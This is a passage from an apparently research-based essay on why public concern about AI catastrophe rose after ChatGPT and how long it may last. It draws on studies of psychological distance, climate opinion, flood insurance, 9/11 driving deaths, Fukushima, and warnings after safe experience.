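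Careless answers alone probably don't explain the result. If one in five voters answered at random and half of those chose "likely", they would account for 10 of the 27 points. The remaining 17 points would come from people who meant it, still almost three times the share who put AI in their top two. A bigger problem would be people who sincerely agree when asked but believe it so weakly that they would answer differently a week later.

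Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same people several times. If voters believe in the danger but don't feel it, their estimates of the risk should stay fairly steady and their reported worry should be low. If they are worried but have more urgent problems, they should report a lot of worry and rank AI higher when they can name more issues. Answers given without conviction should change from one survey to the next, or when the question is worded differently.

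Concern based on feeling should rise when people think of AI as beyond their control and fall when they think of it as a useful tool or have other worries, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

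## Psychological distance, or judging a risk by how remote it seems

Voters who expect AI to end humanity but put the cost of living first may feel that extinction is a long way off. Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how remote an event seems. If ChatGPT made AI catastrophe seem less remote, that might explain why more people took the danger seriously in 2023, even though the argument that AI was dangerous had barely changed.

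### Four kinds of distance

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, measure distance from the self in the here and now. An event can be remote because it lies years ahead or happens far away. It can also be socially remote, because it happens to strangers or to people very unlike oneself, or remote in likelihood, because it is improbable or imaginary.

The theory's central claim is that people picture remote things abstractly and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

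Trope and Liberman also argue that the four distances are connected in people's minds. A machine that made catastrophe seem sooner might therefore also make it seem more likely and easier to picture in detail. People would then worry more, because concrete images stir stronger feelings than abstractions. This explanation depends on several separate steps, and psychologists have very thoroughly tested one of them, the step from distance to abstraction.

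### How the theory has held up

In 1998, Liberman and Trope had 32 people imagine doing 19 everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each one, participants chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. In 2006, Fujita and colleagues had 68 New York students imagine doing similar things in a new apartment either 3 miles or 3,000 miles away. Those who imagined the farther apartment chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.55 standard deviations.

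A 2015 review of many experiments on the theory found a medium-sized effect on average. But half of the experiments on this step had 70 participants or fewer, and small studies overestimate the effect on average if journals mostly publish the successful ones. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and corrected for selective publication, the average effect was close to zero.

In April 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a much larger test, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They repeated the experiments on time and place and designed similar ones for social relation and likelihood, for which they had found no suitable study to copy. The table expresses differences in units of standard deviation, and positive numbers in the third and fourth columns fit the theory. The last column shows how much further away the remote version felt, as rated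 by people who had taken part in one of the other experiments.

| Distance | Near and remote versions | Earlier study | Large test | Felt difference in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Place | A home near one's own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Social relation | A person like oneself or unlike oneself | – | −0.27 | 1.58 |
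| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | – | 0.03 | 1.98 |

Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.1 for tomorrow. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering and people preferred flattering ones for someone like themselves. This effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how flattering the descriptions were.

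Another project found a similar result across a wider range of experiments. Researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with two and a half times as many people. According to the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the SIPS psychology conference in Budapest, 19 of the 20 failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory think the large test was poorly done. A commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, points to inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, faulty translations, and confusing or weak ways of varying distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study, which both found an effect of distance in time.

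Some of these complaints don't seem to explain the result. About 17% of participants failed a question about their instructions, but leaving them out hardly changed the estimates, and laboratories where the remote version felt further away did not find larger effects. The defenders have a better case on the effect of time. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how positive the descriptions sounded, that effect rose from 0.08 to 0.12, which is still only about an eighth of the 1998 figure. Their test also relied on a single questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction.

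Distance therefore probably has very little effect on how abstractly people think. A near danger could still worry people more for other reasons, for instance because they expect to be alive when it arrives.

### Bringing climate change closer

Most research on whether nearness raises concern has been about climate change. For years, many researchers assumed that people did little about it because they expected it to happen far away and in the distant future. The Australian Psychological Society advised campaigners to stress local effects, such as the number of extremely hot days in someone's town.

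Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute found in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by. Their review, which the psychologist Ben Newell describes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), included 27 opinion polls from around the world. Almost half of Americans already believed in 1997 that climate change was occurring, though some of the others may have thought of it as remote. Still, distance probably isn't the main reason people dread climate change so little.

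People who consider the danger near may still assume that others don't. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) reports that three in four adults worldwide now call climate change a very or somewhat serious threat to their country. But in many rich countries, people who call it very serious greatly underestimate how many fellow citizens agree. Newell had warned that talk of psychological distance could encourage this mistake and put people off acting.

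Experiments that try to make climate change seem nearer have had mixed results. The 2023 review of 30 studies found very little evidence that making it seem nearer led people to do more about it. In some studies, support for action was strongest among people who thought of climate change as affecting faraway places. The results may be mixed partly because the messages don't reliably make climate change seem nearer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues found in *Whose house is on fire* that attempts to make it feel closer in time or social relation had inconsistent effects on how distant it seemed.

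The best evidence that nearness matters comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. It compared 11 ways of changing people's views with a control group that read a passage of literature. Reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Belief included agreeing that climate change seriously threatens humanity, so the measure is fairly close to concern. Average belief was already about 86, so it had little room to rise.

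The same intervention seemed to make people do less. Participants could plant up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers, and those in the reduced-distance group planted fewer than the control group. This may be because the intervention took a long time and left people with less patience for the task.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, used a task that avoids this problem. People from six of the countries chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn more money for a charity. Reducing distance made them more willing to work for a climate charity relative to one that provides food. However, the analysis included only 3,055 of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, mostly because many others missed too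 many rounds.

Nearness may also change what people base their judgement on. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* reports two experiments in which people relied more on fear to judge the risk when they thought of climate change as near, and more on their scepticism when they thought of it as distant. If the same is true of AI, a catastrophe that seems nearer would alarm people who are already inclined to fear it, but might have little effect on people who feel no fear.

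A real event can affect concern far more than these short messages. The share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and Newell thinks the bushfires of 2019–20 were almost certainly part of the reason. But he doubts that it helps to describe this as a reduction in psychological distance. The fires killed people and filled the news, and either could explain the rise without psychological distance.

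The same objection applies to AI. Saying that ChatGPT made catastrophe seem closer may be just another way of saying that more people took the risk seriously. Distance can explain concern only if researchers measure the two separately, for example by asking people when they expect a catastrophe and then how worried they are.

### Which distances ChatGPT could have shortened

ChatGPT plausibly made AI catastrophe seem closer in time, because people who were surprised by it also had reason to expect more dangerous machines sooner. British respondents' answers about extinction in their own lifetimes stayed steady, which is evidence against a large change of this kind but not against a small one.

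Likelihood is the other strong candidate, because this distance includes the difference between imaginary things and real ones. Talking machines had been characters in films, and then ChatGPT let people use one on a website. The catastrophe remained imaginary, so ChatGPT shortened this distance only for the machine.

Geographic distance matters much less, because a global disaster would reach people wherever they live. Social distance also matters much less, because human extinction would include oneself and one's family. More Americans came to think that AI might harm them personally, but they could have been thinking of a lost job or a scam rather than a catastrophe.

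A chatbot may also feel socially close because it speaks in the first person and seems to have a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms can make imagined future minds more vivid, but notes that this effect still needs testing. A vivid impression of an AI's mind might also make catastrophe seem less likely if the AI is always polite.

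The step from a helpful assistant to human extinction is still abstract. A flooded street is a small example of what climate change can do, so someone who sees one can picture a larger flood. A conversation with an assistant about a recipe offers no such example of extinction, so a person has to imagine much more capable systems, a reason why those systems would act against people, and a failure to stop them.

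First-hand experience of AI bears much more directly on job losses than on extinction. A translator who watches ChatGPT translate a page has seen a small version of what she fears, and it concerns her own work. Using AI should therefore have reduced the psychological distance of job losses more than that of extinction.

A test of campaign messages on 1,063 people fits this expectation. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. One explanation it offers is that people can't connect extinction with their own lives. Another is that they avoid thinking about death, in which case the message may fail because it feels too close.

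### Headlines about catastrophe and about present harms

If people worry about near dangers instead of remote ones, warnings about catastrophe should have little effect. Critics of such warnings fear the reverse, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three online experiments. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

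Each experiment had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the February experiment, they answered only the capability question, which was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they used all three questions.

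In the June experiment, people rated AI as less capable of causing catastrophe than of causing present harms, and thought catastrophe less likely within ten years. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were comparing the end of humanity with biased decisions. It may be that a ten-point scale leaves no room to express the difference, or that an abstract catastrophe doesn't feel much worse than a harm people can picture.

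The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
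| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
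| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce how seriously they took present harms. The only sign of distraction was the drop in the rated impact of present harms in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, the headlines about catastrophe also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms.

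Hoes and Gilardi say their results show that people worry more about present harms. But none of the three questions was about worry, so the results are better evidence about judged likelihood than about concern.

We would expect higher ratings for present harms whether or not distance matters. These harms are less remote, since they are happening now and to ordinary people. But AI had also already produced biased decisions and misinformation by 2024, so anyone judging the odds carefully would consider more of them within ten years likelier than a catastrophe. The headlines also differed in the kind of harm they described, not just in how remote it was. A better test of distance would describe the same catastrophe to everyone, but tell some people it could come in five years and others that it could come in fifty.

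The experiments show that a few headlines can make catastrophe seem more possible while people still keep a nearer danger in mind, but they don't establish whether governments, funders or newspapers have limited attention to divide. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, catastrophe could still displace present harms from these institutions' attention even if it doesn't displace them in individual readers' minds.

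Each person took part only once, so the experiments also can't show how long the effect of a headline lasts. Suppose a man decided in 2023 that dangerous AI was ten years away. If he remembers the date as 2033, the danger will seem nearer every year even without further news. But he may remember only that it was "about ten years off", and come to think it is further away if chatbots stop surprising him. If most people remember it the second way, the effect of a headline should last only while new evidence keeps the danger seeming near.

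## How long concern lasts after a striking event

Experiments with headlines measure what people think right after reading, so they can't show how much concern remains a year later. Better evidence comes from floods, terrorist attacks, a nuclear accident and stock-market crashes, whose effects researchers have tracked for months or decades. These events are imperfect guides to concern about AI, because most of them killed people or cost them money, and AI had caused no comparable disaster by 2023. They suggest that concern could plausibly last anywhere from about a month to most of a lifetime.

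### Floods and flood insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to pay for a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it after a flood, so the number of policies is a yearly measure of how seriously people take the danger. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched policy counts with the dates of large floods between 1990 and 2007, and compared each town with its own past and with other towns in the same state.

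Flood insurance purchases were flat in the years before a flood. They were 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Even at the peak, a town where 20 of every 100 households had a policy before the flood would have had about 22.

The flood would instead have had a small, lasting effect on a careful homeowner's estimate of risk. Suppose two towns have each had 5 floods in 50 years, and only one of them floods in year 51. If people estimate the yearly risk by dividing floods by years, they now get 11.8% in the flooded town and 9.8% in the other, a gap of 2.0 points. After ten more years without a flood in either town, the estimates are 9.8% and 8.2%, still a gap of 1.6 points.

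Purchases jumped more and fell faster than this kind of calculation predicts. A model that gives older floods less weight fitted the purchases better. With a long record, it works like the learning rule psychologists fit to repeated gambles. If φ, the weight of the newest year, is 0.2, a new flood immediately raises the estimate by about 20 percentage points, but ten years later its effect has shrunk to about 2 points.

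Forgetting is one possible reason for the decline. Another is that people move, and newcomers may know nothing about earlier floods. At the average migration rate in Gallagher's data, 5.5% a year, about 60% of the people who saw a flood would still live there nine years later. He found that a model in which residents count only floods since their arrival could match the rise and fall without any forgetting. Purchases dropped back quickly in growing towns and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, which fits this explanation. But counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from counties with few. A country's population turns over much more slowly than a town's, so if moving explains much of the decline, concern about AI could fade more slowly than flood insurance did.

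Television coverage also increased purchases. In towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in flooded towns, and the effect lasted around six years. Local stations in affected areas broadcast more than three times as many flood stories as stations elsewhere. Once Gallagher accounted for television, living near the flood made little difference, except in the counties right next to it. Homeowners also reacted just as strongly when the flooded place had a different flood history from their own, which made its flood weaker evidence about their own risk.

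*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), a study of 153 counties in Georgia over more than three decades, also found that recent floods increased insurance purchases but that the effect quickly faded.

### Driving after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Passenger miles were 20% lower that October than a year earlier, and 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, suspected that some of these people drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. The number of fatal road crashes was almost identical to the 1996 to 2000 average in the first eight months of 2001, rose above it in each of the 12 months from October, and then returned to normal. The excess totalled 1,505 crashes, roughly 4% of the usual number, and Gigerenzer estimated that they killed 1,595 people, compared with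 the 256 passengers aboard the four hijacked planes.

His figures on miles driven are weaker evidence that the reaction ended after a year. They compare each period with the same months a year earlier. Growth was 0.9% before the attacks, about 3% in the following year and 0.5% in the six months after that. But those last six months were compared with months when driving was already unusually high, so growth should have fallen below zero if people had gone back to their old habits. Driving seems to have stayed about 1.5% above its earlier trend, so either some people kept avoiding planes or people drove more for some other reason. The crash figures don't have this problem, because their baseline is fixed.

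Critics have questioned the link between fear and the deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply with the same title as Gigerenzer's first paper on the subject, asks whether he committed the ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from national totals. The totals can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes research by Alexander Rothman and colleagues, who looked at regional differences and suspected that stress made people drive worse. New airport checks also made flying slower, so people could have chosen to drive without being afraid of flying.

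The extra deaths are better established. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, after allowing for weather, road conditions and existing trends. They also found that the effect weakened over time.

After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, Spaniards took the train less often for only about two months. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no increase in road deaths. Gigerenzer suggests that good public transport helped people return to the trains quickly, and that decades of terrorism had made one more attack less shocking. If he is right about the effect of past terrorism, the same event causes less lasting alarm in people who have already lived with the danger.

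### Nuclear power after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* analysed a survey conducted shortly afterwards of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. Support for nuclear energy fell more in countries closer to Japan and in countries that were building new reactors. The size of the fall did not depend on whether a country already produced nuclear power or had a free press.

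How long the change lasted also depended on the country. British attitudes hardly moved, while many people in Japan lost trust in nuclear safety and in the regulators. The Conversation's *Fukushima's positive legacy* reports that 62% of people across 24 countries opposed nuclear power in May 2011. Two years later, opposition had probably fallen but remained strong in many countries. In China, according to *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018), most aspects of perceived risk had partly returned to their earlier levels, and acceptance had recovered a great deal among the people for whom it had dropped most sharply. But more people opposed a nuclear plant in their own city than before the accident.

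Researchers already disagreed before Fukushima about how public opinion changes after a nuclear accident. Poortinga (2014) lists three accounts: a quick return to normal, a permanent shift in opinion, and a gradual loss of attention. Each account fits the response to Fukushima in some places, which suggests that the size of an accident doesn't determine how long people stay worried. Government decisions may have helped opposition last. Germany, Italy, Belgium and Switzerland all moved away from nuclear power after 2011, while Britain planned new plants. But governments also respond to voters, so it is hard to tell how much policy and public opinion influenced each other.

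### Climate opinion after extreme weather

The shortest-lived effects appear in research on whether heatwaves, storms and floods make people worry about climate change. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence of a weak effect. Several of the studies found more concern or belief after unusually warm days or weeks, but the increase was small and did not outlast the warm weather. Studies that tracked opinion over several years mostly found little or no change.

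People's own reports of extreme weather overstate its effect on concern about climate change. Of the 32 papers that asked people what extreme weather they had experienced, 27 found that those who reported more were also more concerned. But people who are already worried about climate change are more likely to see it in the weather. Papers that used weather records instead found much less consistent results. A later review, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change* (2022), combined 302 studies and found an average correlation of 0.098, which means that differences in experience account for about 1% of the differences in opinion.

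In two American studies, the effect of extreme weather on public opinion faded within months. *Will extreme weather events get Americans to act on climate change?*, published in The Conversation, describes a study that matched storm records with national surveys from 2010 to 2012. People who had lived through about twice the average number of extreme events were roughly 1% more concerned about climate change, while Democrats and Republicans differed by about 20%. Events more than three months old typically made no difference. *Extreme weather has limited effect on attitudes toward climate policies* (2017) reports that the effect on support for climate adaptation policies, such as limits on building near the coast, was gone after a month.

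These studies mostly cover the ordinary run of bad weather, so they are weaker evidence about how people react to a much larger disaster.

The table sets the measured cases side by side.

| Event | What researchers measured | Size of the effect | Time to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in one's own town | Flood-insurance policies per person | 9% more policies | About nine years |
| Flood elsewhere in the same television market | Flood-insurance policies per person | About 3% more policies | About six years |
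| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Fatal road crashes, compared with 1996–2000 | About 4% more crashes | About one year |
| Madrid bombings of 2004 | Train travel | A smaller drop than in American flying | About two months |
| Fukushima accident of 2011 | Surveys of attitudes to nuclear power | 62% opposed across 24 countries after two months | Partial recovery in China; still strong opposition in many countries after two years |
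| Extreme weather in the United States | Concern about climate change | About 1% more concern with twice the usual number of events | About three months |
| Extreme weather in the United States | Support for climate adaptation policies | Small | About one month |

Concern lasted longest when people were asked about something close to what had happened. A flood is direct evidence about floods, but a storm is evidence about climate change only to someone who connects the two. A chat with ChatGPT is similarly far removed from an AI catastrophe, which is a reason to expect any concern it raises to fade quickly.

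The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, however. Insurance companies send renewal notices, so a household may keep paying for years after it has stopped worrying, whereas people give their opinion afresh each time a pollster asks. This may explain some of the difference between nine years and three months.

### Caution that lasts for decades

People who grew up during the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding the stock market all their lives. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel tested whether living through bad markets has this effect, using American surveys of household finances from 1964 to 2007. For each household, they calculated how stocks had performed in each year since the head of the household was born. They compared people of different ages in the same survey, adjusting for age, income and wealth.

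Households that had lived through worse markets were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Poor returns on either shares or bonds made people avoid only that type of investment. According to the abstract of the published version of *Depression Babies*, people who had experienced low returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so the experience seems to have changed their expectations.

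The crash of 2008 shows how slowly such an effect should fade. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that, other things being equal, the crash would lower share ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds, from about 20%, and by about 3 points among 60-year-olds. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the crash made up 6.7% of the lifetime average that guides investment, twice what it would be if all 30 years counted equally. Its weight falls to 3.8% when that person is 40 and 1.7% at 60, when most of the effect has gone but the crash still counts almost exactly as much as an average year.

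Some economic theories assume that everybody gives too much weight to the last year or two. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) object that such theories can't explain why economic shocks appear to change investment and spending for decades.

Investors may differ from flood victims because a bad market can take away savings that people need for years, and because share prices are in the news every day. People who sell their shares also miss the recovery, which is the hot-stove effect again. But the study counted market returns since birth as experience for everybody, whether or not they had owned shares. Some of that experience must have come from parents, neighbours and the news, so people can learn a lasting lesson from other people's losses.

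### When the unusual becomes normal

People can also stop noticing a change while it continues. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens with weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those about weather in each county and week, taking more posts as a sign that people found the weather more remarkable.

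People commented more when temperatures were unusual, but much less in places that had already had several such years. A cold spell was no longer remarkable in a county that had had similar cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row. Moore and colleagues concluded that people's idea of normal weather comes from what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Psychologists and ecologists call this kind of change in what seems normal a shifting baseline.

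A baseline that shifts with recent experience can hide a large change. Suppose summers get warmer by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each summer with the average of those two to eight years before. The middle of that period is five years back, so every summer feels 5 × 0.05 = 0.25°C warmer than normal. After 60 years, summers are 3°C warmer than at the start but still feel only 0.25°C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for this century and found that about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected.

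The weather kept affecting people's mood after they stopped commenting on it. The researchers scored how positive or negative people's posts were, leaving out any that mentioned weather. Uncomfortable temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect was just as clear after five to ten years of exposure.

If people judge AI the way they judge weather, a single leap in ability should seem ordinary within a few years. Steady improvement would keep them mildly surprised, and only faster improvement would surprise them more. The number of people talking about AI could then stay level or fall while the systems became far more capable. The timescale may not be the same, though, because seasons come once a year, while a regular user can get used to a new chatbot in a week.

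### Two accounts of public attention

In 1972, the political economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in his essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, only specialists and activists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix it. Next they find out what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about the problem, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though still more than before the cycle began.

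Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies digital technology, described a similar pattern for new technologies in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Adults worried about radio in the 1940s, and later about television, video games and social media. In her account, a new technology causes alarm, and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can answer, a newer technology has become popular and people worry about that instead.

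On Downs's account, concern about AI should decline when people see what they would lose by slowing it down, such as cheaper services or jobs that depend on it. On Orben's, it should decline when a newer technology arrives, but this may not happen in the usual way because many newer technologies are likely to be AI systems themselves. Orben's examples also involve fears of harm to users, mostly children. Parents could check those fears against how their own children were doing, but nobody can check a fear of extinction this way.

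Both accounts are hard to test with a graph of public concern alone, because concern can fall when the danger does. George Loewenstein and Jane Mather avoided this difficulty in *Dynamic Processes in Risk Perception* (1990) by comparing concern about several problems with measures of how serious those problems were. Concern about some problems roughly followed the measured risk, while concern about others surged when the risk had barely changed. A change in concern is therefore not enough to show that people have panicked or grown bored.

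Flood insurance is an especially clean case because purchases rose and fell while the yearly chance of a flood stayed about the same. The change was in people, not in the danger. The curve looks like the one Downs described, but his explanation, that concern falls when people discover a hidden cost, doesn't fit well because homeowners knew the price of insurance before the flood. Forgetting and moving house can produce the same curve. If concern about AI peaks and then declines, the shape of the curve won't show which of these causes was at work. Loewenstein and Mather could also compare concern with measured risk for the problems they studied, but there is no measured risk of AI catastrophe.

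### What makes concern last, and what AI had in 2023

Concern seems to last longer when people have suffered a personal loss. The response in flooded towns was about three times as large as in towns that only saw the flood on television, and it lasted longer. Howe and colleagues describe a study of four American communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires, in which the harm people felt the event had done them predicted their views on climate change, but their distance from it didn't. However, insurance purchases rose equally after expensive and cheap floods. Nobody had suffered a loss from an AI catastrophe by 2023, so the closest case in the table is the towns that only saw the flood on television, where the response was smaller but still lasted several years.

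Repeated reminders renew concern but do not necessarily make it permanent. When a second flood hit the same town, purchases rose and fell just as they had after the first. Investors, however, relied on a running average of past years, so the effects of several bad years added up. In 2023, Bing's chatbot, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all reminded people of AI within six months of ChatGPT's release. Each new system could do more than the last, so these reminders also gave people new information, unlike a second flood of the usual kind. If the reminders stopped, concern based on surprise should start to fade. The Madrid case suggests that each new reminder may also shock people less than the one before.

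New institutions can keep a danger on the agenda after most people have lost interest. Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up at the height of a cycle usually survive it. For the same reason, Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed insurance would keep households covered when their memory of a flood fades. AI gained an institution of this kind in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an AI Safety Institute. Such bodies publish findings that journalists can report, which can remind the public of the danger. They might also calm people who take an institute's existence as a sign that somebody is dealing with the problem. Governments will probably keep giving the danger some priority while ordinary people worry about it less.

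The last condition is whether the event taught people anything. A flood in a town with a long record of floods teaches very little, and a homeowner who has already read the flood map has no good reason to react. Someone who thought fluent machines were decades away learned from ChatGPT that they already existed, and that stays true however familiar the chatbot becomes. But a lesson can outlast the behaviour it caused. Americans learned from the attacks of 2001 that hijackers might crash airliners on purpose, and they presumably still knew this when the extra road deaths stopped a year later.

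In 2023, people were often reminded of AI risk, learned more about what AI could do and saw new institutions begin to form, but they had not suffered personal loss from an AI catastrophe. Evidence from floods and terrorism suggests that their fear should have weakened considerably within about a year unless something renewed it. Their knowledge of AI's abilities could last much longer, as could the higher priority governments gave the subject.

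These durations are all measured from events that ended, such as floods and hijackings. AI companies kept releasing more capable systems after 2023, so no one could observe how long that spring's concern would take to fade on its own. If a 2025 poll finds that people are worried about AI, they may be remembering 2023 or reacting to a system released the month before.

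## What familiarity does to perceived risk

By 2025, many people answering such polls had used chatbots for two years. People tend to be relaxed about things they use every day, so we might expect concern about AI to have fallen as chatbots became ordinary. "Familiarity" can mean frequent contact with a technology, knowledge of how it works, or a record of using it without harm, and these may not have the same effect on concern.

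### Contact, knowledge and a harmless record

Frequent contact can make a danger feel smaller through habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly without consequence, even if they learn nothing new about it. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes a "familiarity effect" that researchers have found for many kinds of product, in which people are less likely to notice, remember or obey a warning the better they know the product. He adds that people's ratings of how familiar a product is don't closely match how much they have used it. Someone who has seen many advertisements and news stories about ChatGPT might therefore feel familiar with it after very little use.

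Knowledge changes what people believe, which can make them more or less worried. Understanding a technology makes it seem less unknown and so usually less frightening. But someone who reads that engineers can't fully explain a chatbot's behaviour has learned a reason to worry. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, found that Serbian women who viewed AI more positively were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The study suggests that these women may have known more about ChatGPT, including its risks.

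A woman who has had 1,000 chatbot conversations without harm can be fairly confident that the chance of harm in each is below 0.3%, because at that rate she would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding harm in all 1,000. That figure applies to chatbots like the ones she used, not to a far more capable system that a company might build in 2030. But a long run of safe outcomes also leads people to give rare events too little weight in their choices, and they may underweight the risks of the future system as well.

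These three kinds of familiarity often occur together, but a person can have one without the others. An office worker may use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. A security tester may use it just as often, understand it well and spend the day watching it misbehave. Both would tell a pollster that they were very familiar with AI.

### Warnings that come after safe experience

Someone who has used a technology safely for years may respond less to a warning than a newcomer does. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested this with students who chose between two buttons 100 times for real money. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students read about the possible loss before they started, and others only after 50 choices. Those warned late also read that the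 odds had been the same from the beginning.

In their second experiment, students saw what both buttons paid each time, so by the halfway point everyone in the analysis had seen the same 50 safe results. From then on, both groups also knew the same odds. Yet in the second half, students who read the warning early chose the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read it late. In the third experiment, the computer held back any loss until the end of the session, and the figures were 46% and 71%. A similar difference of 19 points in the first experiment was only marginally significant.

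The late group's choices were defensible in themselves, because the risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average. But the order of the information made a difference, which is puzzling because someone who followed Bayes' rule would reach the same estimate of the risk whether the warning came before or after the safe results.

Habit explains part of the effect, because students tended to repeat their recent choices and the late group had been pressing the risky button most of the time. Barron and colleagues estimated that the difference in habits at the halfway point accounted for only 10–30% of the effect. The rest came from the late group giving the warning less weight.

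The paper also reports that when American regulators put their strongest warning on cisapride, a stomach drug, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. The repeat users had not been harmed so far, though many may also have kept taking the drug because it worked for them.

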